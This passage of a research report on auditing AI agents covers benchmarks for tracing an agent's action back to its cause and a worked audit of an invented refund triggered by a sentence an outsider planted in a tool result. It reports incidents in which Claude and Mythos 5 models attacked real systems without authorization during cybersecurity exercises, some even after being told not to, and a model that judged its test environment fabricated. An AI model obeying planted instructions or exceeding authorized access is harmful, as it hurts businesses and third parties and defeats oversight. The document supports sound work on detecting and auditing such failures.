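With Granite, incremental scoring ranked the source first for only one question, far less often than random guessing would, but ranked it in the top three for 42% of questions. This again suggests that an irrelevant component regularly ranks first.

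The gradient method had an advantage in this comparison because it was the only one given the question, and its rankings do depend on the question. When Liu and colleagues asked a different question about the same 40 transcripts and actions, the average of 1 divided by the original source's rank fell from 0.67 to 0.36, while the source that answered the new question averaged 0.70. For auditors with time to read a few units, the top five matter more than the top one, and they contained the source for 81% to 87% of questions.

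#### The comparison with larger models

An auditor could also simply give the transcript and the question to a stronger language model. The best such model in the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found the source for 60.4% of questions, and the combined system of small models found it for 64.5%. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 57.3–63.6% and 61.2–67.8%. The averages also hide large differences between kinds of questions:

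| Question | Small models combined | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy basis | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Failure propagation | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Parameter source | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Unsafe behavior | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The small models' overall lead depends on how many questions of each kind the benchmark contains. When Liu and colleagues removed every question whose label a reviewer had flagged, the small models' lead over Claude shrank to 70.4% against 67.9%. If each kind of question counted equally, Claude was slightly ahead on the remaining questions, 66.4% to 65.0%. Stronger models have also come out since. Choosing a method for each question therefore makes more sense than using one method for all of them. For example, to find where a ZIP code came from, an auditor could start with a text search for its first appearance.

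All three small models agreed on the source for 38% of the questions, and in those cases they were right 77% of the time. Disagreement among them is a useful warning sign and a reason to check more units, but their agreement is not enough to confirm the source.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Related research looks for the decisive error in a failed run, which is different from the source of an action. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed, and considers only the model's own actions as candidates. For the refund, the decisive error could be the agent's decision in unit 120, but not the planted sentence in unit 37, because the agent didn't write it.

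The usual benchmark is Who&When, with 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Software assembled some of the teams and people designed the others. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recounts, the best methods in the original tests identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Liu and colleagues compared their gradients with those earlier results, and ReCast has since done better:

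| Method | Teams assembled by software | Teams designed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Random step | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o, binary search | 16.6% | 6.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 23.8% | 15.5% |
| Jin and colleagues | 45.4% | 33.3% |

The gradient method scored 23.8% in the first column, less than five points above random guessing, and 15.5% in the second, about eleven points above. The second result is therefore better relative to random guessing, even though the score is lower.

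Jin and colleagues used about 1,500 labeled failed runs to train a small network to recognize decisive errors from the internal activations of a 27-billion-parameter model as it read the runs. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) needs no such training. It uses a language model to map which steps used information from which earlier ones, then follows suspected errors along that map. It found the exact step in 52.7% of all Who&When runs. Without the maps of dependencies and of how errors spread, accuracy fell to 36.4%.

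Scores are much higher on the Who&When Pro benchmark. ReCast reached 91.4% after training on other runs from the benchmark, compared with 25.7% for random guessing. The runs average 7.5 steps and researchers inserted the errors on purpose, so this result is weak evidence of how accurately unplanned errors can be traced in long transcripts.

### Whether longer runs are harder to trace

The benchmark by Chen and colleagues can't settle this. Its transcripts average between 7 and 22 components, depending on the environment and the kind of action, and the longest has 97. The average distance from cause to action is under four components, and the longest is 23. In the refund transcript, there are 163 units between the planted sentence and the refund.

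*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps. The agents worked on software, command-line tasks, travel plans, consumer services and websites. In the median run, 48 steps follow the decisive error. The best method found the exact step of that error in 24.1% of runs and came within five steps in 37.4%. The next best found the exact step in 13.2%. With the same language model, the five older methods found the exact step in 30% to 36% of runs in the Who&When dataset, but in only 3% to 13% of runs in *LongRCA Bench*. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the tasks and agent teams also differ between the two datasets, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of length.

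Comparisons within one dataset are somewhat better evidence. On Who&When, Deng and colleagues' method found the exact step containing the error in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130. Part of this decline comes from having more steps to choose from. Random guessing is right 5% of the time with 20 steps and 1.25% with 80, so the method could be about 9 times better than chance on shorter runs and 14 times better on longer ones. An auditor still picks the wrong step more often in a long run, but the method hasn't necessarily become worse at recognizing errors.

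In LongRCA Bench, all six methods were most accurate on the shortest group of runs, but accuracy rose and fell among the longer groups. For the best method, it rose from 18.6% in the second-longest group to 23.6% in the longest. Accuracy also didn't consistently fall as more steps followed the error. The amount of text may matter more. On the travel and consumer-service tasks, all six methods did worse on the logs with the most text than on those with the least. Longer logs may also come from harder tasks, though, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

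The software runs are the clearest evidence that length is not the whole problem. They average 287 steps, well above the benchmark's average, yet the best method found the error in 38.3% of them, its highest rate for any kind of run. The other five methods found it in only 1% to 8%. The best method retrieves the text of suspicious steps along with the instructions one agent passed to another, then judges whether the error was already in the instructions. The software runs record these instructions explicitly, which may be why the method did so well on them. However, in a test on 200 runs, removing the instructions lowered accuracy only from 28.0% to 24.5%, which could be due to chance.

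Attribution can also fail after the relevant text has been found. In tests by Deng and colleagues, the labeled step was among the final candidates in 83.2% of runs, but the language model chose it in only 52.7%. The remaining difficulty is telling the original error from later steps that repeat it, which can get harder in longer runs if agents keep building on the error.

All six methods tested on LongRCA Bench have a language model read the log. None computes leave-one-out scores, Shapley values or gradients, so the results don't show how accurate those measures would be on runs this long.

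### What the labels measure

Accuracy on these benchmarks measures agreement with a label, and people often disagree about the right label. For 294 runs in LongRCA Bench, at least two people independently searched for the decisive error. Pairs of annotators chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. Experts then settled the disagreements and removed unclear cases. A method that matches the final label in 24.1% of runs looks less poor when compared with the 40.3% agreement between annotators. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) also describes step labels as costly and often ambiguous.

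Annotators agreed more in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which presents the failure benchmark TraceElephant. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.72 on which agent was responsible for a failure and 0.64 on which step was.

The two reviewers of A3Bench agreed on 97.2% of the 109 questions that both checked, but their task was easier because they only judged whether a source proposed by GPT-5.6 was correct. People may accept a plausible proposal that they would not have chosen themselves. Even so, at least one reviewer flagged 17.6% of all the labels because another source was also plausible. Chen and colleagues rely even more on language models, which write the labels, review them and repair those that fail the review before people verify the result. Labels made this way may favor methods that ask a language model for the cause, since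 both depend on which causes a language model is likely to propose.

Most of these benchmarks accept only one answer. If two tool results contain the planted sentence and the label names the first, a method that ranks the second highest is marked wrong, although either copy could have caused the refund. Who&When Pro accepts several answers for some runs. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents. The system tests possible causes separately by replay where it can, and keeps the label "multi-cause" or "unknown" when it can't isolate one. Benchmarks that allowed such labels could also test whether a method recognizes when the evidence is insufficient.

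The most serious limitation is that a person or model usually chooses the label by reading the transcript, without testing whether the agent would have acted differently if the context had been different. Suppose an annotator labels the planted sentence as the cause of the refund because it openly demands one, but the agent would have issued the refund anyway because of its memory of well-rated refunds. A method that correctly ranks the memory first would be marked wrong. Such labels are least reliable when the real cause is one a reader wouldn't expect, which is also when audits most need attribution.

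Liu and colleagues could compute gradients from the acting model itself for 255 questions about transcripts by Qwen3.5 9B. Two Granite models ranked the labeled sources higher than Qwen's own gradients did, even though they were much worse at reproducing Qwen's actions. If the labels recorded what influenced Qwen, its own gradients should have had an advantage. Gradients are imperfect, so this doesn't prove that the labels record what a careful reader would call the source, but it is consistent with that view.

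Researchers can avoid relying on a reader to identify the cause by planting it themselves. In *TRACE*, Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026) generated 60 conversations of up to 16 steps, each with a known fault such as an outdated knowledge-base entry. Their method identified the faulty step in 72.7% of cases. But the transcripts are synthetic, so knowing the fault doesn't show what would have changed a real agent's behavior.

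Researchers could check existing labels by replacing the labeled text and replaying the run, which would show how often that text actually changes what the agent does. For a cause as strong as the planted sentence, about a dozen replays with the original text and a dozen with the replacement are enough, so checking 50 randomly chosen labels would take about 1,200 replays.

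## Carrying out an audit and reporting its uncertainty

Published investigations of real incidents involving AI agents have relied on reading, questioning and replay. Attribution scores seem to be rare in them.

### How developers and evaluators investigate agents now

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The investigators read the models' reasoning, asked follow-up questions at chosen points, examined internal activations, and edited transcripts before letting the models continue. They didn't list attribution scores for the input among their methods.

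Auditors can learn a lot from edits alone. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target. When investigators resumed the unedited transcript, the model acted against the company's systems about 69% of the time. When they added a registration record showing that the company was years old, the rate was still 67%. A banner prohibiting access lowered it to 23%, and a prohibition from the operator lowered it to zero. The model therefore responded to information about authorization, but not to further evidence that the company was real.

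In a similar AISI experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 continued from, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that its target was a real person unrelated to the exercise. The model kept attacking in every sample. When they also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (95% interval 4% to 30%).

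These experiments test explanations the investigators already had in mind. Investigators would have had no reason to edit an overlooked line in an old tool result, even if it had mattered. Attribution can help by scoring every unit, including those nobody suspects. Wang and colleagues used TracLLM to find the joke comment behind a Google search summary that recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, but this was a demonstration by outside researchers, not an audit of an agent.

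### What the auditor's access allows

| Access | Available methods | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Gradients, ablations and replays | Computing time |
| Probabilities of a fixed text | Ablations and replays | No gradients |
| Generated text only | Replays, or scores from a proxy model | Rare actions take many replays, and the proxy may rely on different text |

Some services report probabilities only for the tokens a model generates and a few alternatives. That can be enough if the refund tool is among the alternatives reported when the agent chooses a tool. If a service returns only text, the auditor can sample the next action 100 times for each ablation, which easily distinguishes a refund probability of 50% from one of 2%, but not 0.1% from 0.01%.

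Auditors can add a proxy model at any level of access, and it takes little compute. The small models that Liu and colleagues used each took under three seconds to rank the units of a transcript. Asking a language model to read the transcript and name the cause also takes little compute, but Wang and colleagues found that malicious instructions in the text can mislead a model that is asked to cite its sources. For example, the sentence that caused the refund could also contain an instruction to blame the customer.

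The audit also depends on how much of the agent's reasoning the auditor can see. Järviniemi and colleagues had the models' full reasoning, but an outside auditor may get only a summary. If the summary omits the plan in unit 120, the auditor is computing probabilities for a context the agent never had, and may credit other units with the plan's effect.

### Preserving what the model received

The auditor first saves the exact input to the refund call, including the standing instructions, tool definitions and message markers, along with the model version and sampling settings. The auditor also needs the state of the tools at each point where a replay starts.

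In a long run, the model's input can differ from the log. When the context fills up, many agents replace earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction. In the Mythos 5 incident that Anthropic assessed, this happened twice in about 1,880 actions. When asked shortly before the second compaction, the model almost never acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. Immediately afterwards, it did so in about 40% of its answers. An auditor who scored the complete log would credit text the model could no longer read and would miss the summary. The log should therefore keep every context as the model received it. The auditor can then treat the summary as a unit and trace it to its own sources, as with the plan.

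*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls on developers to log an agent's inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on decisions. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), which addresses the security of agents that use tools, proposes that logs show what the agent saw, what authority it used and which external component influenced the outcome. A log can record what the agent saw, but at best it contains only the agent's own account of what influenced it. The auditor has to measure that influence afterwards, which is possible only if the inputs have been kept.

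A signed log can still be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes integrity from completeness and gives the example of a log that someone has trimmed and signed again. If unit 37 were missing from such a log, the signature would still be valid and the auditor would blame something else. The order system's own record of lookups could expose the gap. Nian and colleagues propose an "Auditability Card" for deployed agents, a short document covering questions such as what happens when logs are missing.

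In October 2026, the international logging standard ISO/IEC 24970 was still a final draft and the European prEN 18229-1 was still awaiting approval. The logging duties in Article 12 of the EU's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, which may not include a refund agent.

### Fixing the question and the rules

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* also requires the auditor to fix the policy, scope, records and decision rule before the check. This is just as important for attribution, because an auditor who picks the units, baseline and threshold after seeing the scores can find a plausible cause in almost any transcript.

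For the refund, the auditor might write down the following:

- The question is why the agent chose the refund tool instead of a status check.
- The units are messages, reasoning steps and tool results. Text from outsiders is split into sentences.
- Screening will select ten candidates for replay.
- The smallest effect worth detecting is 20 percentage points.
- The audit will end without a finding if the controls fail twice or if no candidate is confirmed.

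### Controls at full length

A control is a transcript in which the cause of an action is known. The auditor picks a harmless test action that the agent would not otherwise take, such as attaching the label K-417 to the order, and inserts a sentence requesting it into a tool result. The agent then continues from that point, so any plan it writes in response becomes part of the transcript. If the auditor only pasted the sentence into the old transcript, none of the later text would be a response to it, and the control would not test whether the method can trace a cause through later text.

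The auditor must confirm that the sentence causes the action by replaying the run with and without it. If it has no effect, the control is invalid, and the auditor has to reword the sentence before judging the method. A sentence that the agent always obeys tests only the easiest case, so the auditor should word it to produce the label about as often as the weakest cause they want to find would produce a refund.

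The auditor also adds ten inert units to each control, such as lookups for unrelated orders, with the same formats and lengths as real units. The auditor can check that they are inert by removing all ten together and replaying the run. A high score for an inert unit is a false alarm.

Suppose the auditor creates 30 controls with the sentence in different positions, and the screening includes the sentence among its ten candidates in 27 of them. The detection rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of 74% to 97%. The screening also selects 6 of the 300 inserted inert units. Choosing ten of about 210 units at random in each control would select about 14 of them, so the method does not favor text just because it was inserted.

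If the method finds only sentences close to the action, later text is probably getting credit that belongs to earlier sentences, and the auditor should also score what influenced the agent's plans. If long inert units keep appearing on the list, the auditor should change how token scores are combined into unit scores. If false alarms look random, more samples should help. The auditor must test any revised method on new controls, since the revision may fit only the old ones.

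#### Why short controls are not enough

Running the controls on an excerpt of 20 units would be an easier test than running them on the full context. A list of ten candidates would include the cause half the time by chance, compared with 5% of the time among 200 units. An excerpt also has fewer irrelevant units that could outrank the cause, and it may need fewer integration steps.

A cause's effect can also change with its distance from the action. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope into the Mythos 5 transcript near points where the model took harmful actions, and measured how often the model stopped.

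| Model turns between reminder and action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The controls need to match the real transcript in length, kinds of text and the approximate position of the cause. In the refund transcript, 163 units separate the planted sentence from the refund. A control with the sentence just before the action would test the method on a much stronger direct influence than the one it has to find. Adding irrelevant filler to an excerpt restores the length but not the plans, copies and summaries that agents produce as they work.

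Running 30 controls with 40 random orders each takes about 5.6 days on the processor assumed earlier, or under five hours on 30 such processors.

### Screening the refund transcript

The figures in this example are invented. The auditor has the model's weights and keeps the company's instructions and the customer's first message in every run. The value function is the log-probability of the refund tool's name minus the log-probability of the status-check tool's name. Neutral tool results serve as the baseline.

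The auditor first checks the log by running the model on the saved context and comparing the probability of the original call with the results of replaying that single step. If the model almost never makes the call, the saved context is probably missing something, and there is no point in computing attribution scores until the auditor finds it.

The auditor then estimates Shapley values from 20 random orders and repeats the calculation with 20 new orders from a different random seed, which doubles the sample. The auditor runs another 20 orders with a second baseline, which takes its replacement text from other customers' lookups. Altogether this takes about 12,000 model runs, or 6.7 hours. Because the agent's plan can obscure the sources it was based on, the auditor also computes leave-one-out scores for the text of the plan.

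| Unit | 20 orders | 20 new orders | Second baseline | Score for the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120: the agent's plan | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.5 | – |
| 160: memory of well-rated refunds | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | – |
| 37: planted sentence | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| 63: error from the shipping service | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 88: delivery log | 1.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

After the first 20 orders, the delivery log ranks above the planted sentence, but the log's score disappears with new orders, so the auditor drops it. The shipping error's score is stable across orders but changes sign with the baseline, perhaps because the neutral text, "The lookup returned no information", itself gives the agent a reason to offer a refund. The auditor keeps the shipping error as a candidate because one baseline gives it a positive score. The planted sentence has a modest score for the refund and by far the highest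 score for the plan, so it also becomes a candidate.

Integrated Gradients would be an alternative way to screen, with 500 steps and then 1,000. In either case, each check has its own sign of failure:

| Check | Sign of failure | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the original call | The model almost never makes it | Restore missing context, markers or the right model version |
| Double the integration steps | Leading scores move, or the completeness gap is large compared with them | Add steps where the output changes fastest, or switch to ablations |
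| Double the samples with new seeds | Units enter or leave the list | Keep sampling, or score larger units first |
| Use a second baseline | A score changes sign or size | Read both replacements and settle the question by replay |
| Remove the leading units together | The refund remains likely | Search the remaining text for copies and alternative causes |

### Confirming the candidates

For each of the ten candidates, the auditor replays the run from just after that unit, 160 times with the original text and 160 times with a harmless replacement. The 3,200 replays take 11 days on one machine at five minutes each.

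A replay counts as a refund if the agent calls the refund tool. This rule is more reliable than having a language model judge each outcome, and Shah also prefers fixed rules. When outcomes have to be judged, comparisons between versions are more reliable than the rates themselves, as Anthropic says of its own results, because a grader's errors tend to affect both versions.

If the refund rates are p₁ with the original text and p₂ with the replacement, the interval for the difference after n replays of each is

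(p₁ − p₂) ± z √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

For a single test at 95% confidence, z is 1.96. With ten candidates, the auditor divides the 5% error rate by ten, which raises z to 2.81.

| Replaced text | Refunds with original | Refunds with replacement | Difference in points | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted sentence | 90 of 160 | 4 of 160 | 54 | 42 to 65 |
| Memory of well-rated refunds | 144 of 160 | 128 of 160 | 10 | −1 to 21 |
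| Shipping error | 88 of 160 | 91 of 160 | −2 | −17 to 14 |

If the intervals for the other seven candidates all include zero, the planted sentence is the only confirmed cause. The memory's interval of 2 to 18 points would have been enough if it were the only candidate, but with ten candidates, at least one difference that large is more likely to arise by chance. To check whether the memory is a cause, the auditor can run about 200 new replays per version and analyze them separately. Combining them with the old replays would bias the result in the memory's favor, because the auditor chose to retest it for its promising first result.

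The replays for the memory have such a high refund rate because they start after the agent has written its plan. They therefore measure only the memory's effect after that point.

Replays can also mislead if the model notices that its environment isn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the incident for this reason. In a separate simulated evaluation, that model stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. An auditor should search the reasoning in every replay for such statements and compare their frequency between versions. If they are common, the simulator needs more realistic tool results before the replays can count as evidence.

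### When to stop without a finding

An audit should end without a finding if the auditor can't reproduce the call, if the method fails on two sets of controls, or if replays confirm none of the ten candidates. In the last case, the auditor can run one more set of replays with all ten candidates replaced together to help explain the failure. If refunds become rare, the candidates probably act in combination. If refunds remain common, the cause is in text that the screening missed or in something outside the transcript, such as the model's training.

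The action may also have been an unlikely outcome. In one incident that Anthropic assessed, a model stopped attacking after it recognized a real company. When investigators replayed the run from that point, the model backed down in only 5.5% of replays. If an agent issues the refund in only 2% of unedited replays, distinguishing that rate from zero takes about 390 replays per version, even for a single candidate. The auditor may have to report that the context made the refund possible but not likely.

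*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* includes "undecidable" as a possible verdict, and a failed search for a cause should get the same verdict. If the screening lists 90% of real causes and the replays detect 80% of those, the audit finds about 72% and misses the rest. A failed search is therefore only weak evidence that no text in the transcript caused the refund.

### Which claims need which evidence

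| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This sentence made the refund more likely | One replay comparison with a corrected interval above zero |
| This sentence had no important effect | An interval that lies entirely within limits set in advance |
| Either text was enough, or both were needed | Replays with both texts, with each alone and with neither |
| No other text was needed | Replays with the sentence and only the text that defines the task |
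| Nothing else contributed | Tests of every unit and of combinations of units |

The shipping error shows why failing to detect an effect isn't enough to conclude that there is none. The interval for the error's effect runs from −17 to 14 points, so the replays rule out a 20-point effect but not a 10-point one.

Replays measure how often the agent issues refunds, but a company may want to know whether the sentence made the difference in this particular run. The rates give a lower limit on the probability that it did. The sentence raised the share of refunds from 2.5% to 56%, so at least 54 of every 56 refunds in runs with the sentence, or about 96%, would not have occurred without it. If the true rate without the sentence is 6%, the upper end of its 95% interval, the limit is about 89%. Both limits apply to runs that match this one up to unit 37.

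The low rate without the sentence also shows that the rest of the transcript rarely leads to a refund by itself. But the sentence may not have worked alone, since the memory, a vague policy or an apologetic earlier message could have made the agent more likely to act on it. Testing all 19,900 pairs of units at 160 replays each would take one machine about 30 years, and it would still leave out combinations of three or more.

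A more practical test is to keep the planted sentence and replace everything that doesn't define the task. If the refund rate stays near 56%, the replaced text wasn't needed to produce that rate. But a memory that encouraged refunds and a policy that discouraged them could have offset each other, so the auditor still couldn't claim that nothing else contributed.

### A model report

A report on the invented audit could read:

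> A sentence planted by an outsider in tool result 37 made the refund more likely. In replays from that point, the agent issued a refund in 90 of 160 runs with the sentence and in 4 of 160 runs with a harmless sentence of the same length. The difference is 54 percentage points, with an interval of 42 to 65 after correction for ten tests. Replacing a stored memory of well-rated refunds lowered the refund rate from 90% to 80%, but the corrected interval of −1 to 21 points includes zero, so the audit doesn't settle whether the memory also contributed. The screening covered all 200 units of the context that the model received. In 30 controls of the same length, it listed the known cause in 27 (90%, interval 74% to 97%). Each control had a single cause, so the audit doesn't show how reliably the screening finds repeated or joint causes. The replays used the recorded model version and a copy of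 the order system. Their results describe this transcript and may not apply to other customers. The evidence doesn't rule out other causes or establish what the agent intended.

The raw attribution scores belong in an appendix, together with the value function, both baselines, the number of samples and the random seeds. If the scores appeared in the main text, readers could easily mistake the planted sentence's Shapley value for its share of the blame.

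The auditor should also keep enough material for someone else to repeat the audit. Anthropic published the transcript of its Mythos 5 incident and agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to its records and staff. A company usually can't publish a customer's messages, but it can let a second auditor, bound by confidentiality, rerun the controls and the replays that decided the finding.
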